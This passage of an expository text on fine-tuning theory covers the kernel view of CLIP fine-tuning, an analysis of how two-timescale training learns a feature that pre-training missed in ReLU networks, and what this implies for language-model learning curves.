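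Larger models seem to stay closer to their kernels. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares ways of fine-tuning CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. Ordinary fine-tuning was consistently the most accurate, but in larger models it had a smaller lead over both the fine-tuned linearised model and a linearised model given the ordinarily fine-tuned weights. The suggested explanation is that larger models have more parameters to spare and so behave more like kernels. This fits the theory of width but doesn't show how the lead depends on n.

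### A feature that pre-training missed

The kernel at θ0 can fail completely if the new task needs a feature that the pre-trained network lacks. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses such a case, with d-dimensional Gaussian inputs and labels that are a sum of rectified linear units with perpendicular weight vectors. The pre-trained network has already learned all but one of these units, and it has a spare unit with tiny weights pointing in a random direction.

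Kernel regression at these starting weights can't learn the task exactly, however many examples it has. The gradient for each unit's weights is zero on one side of its threshold and proportional to the input on the other. A weighted sum of these gradients can bend only where an existing unit switches on, and the missing unit bends somewhere else. Part of the target therefore lies in directions with zero eigenvalues, so the kernel's error levels off above zero as the sample grows.

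Actual training can turn the spare unit towards the missing feature. Boursier and Flammarion let the output weights adjust much faster than the hidden ones, which idealises the common practice of using different step sizes for different layers. Each unit then turns at a rate inversely proportional to its squared length, so the tiny spare unit turns quickly while the units from pre-training hardly move. A number of examples proportional to d is enough to recover the missing feature, however many features pre-training had already supplied, but is not enough when training starts from random weights.

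The transfer theory of Lauditi and colleagues can also allow features to change during fine-tuning, but this result also gives a sample size at which a specific new feature becomes learnable. This result assumes perfect pre-training and only one missing feature, so it is far from a model of RoBERTa.

It does suggest another explanation for the learning curves that Lin and colleagues measured. In the slow phase, a language model may mostly reuse its pre-trained features, and the steeper phase may begin once there are enough examples to learn new ones. A fixed kernel can also produce a slow start, so measuring the kernel before and after fine-tuning, at sample sizes on either side of the bend in the curve, would help to tell the two explanations apart.
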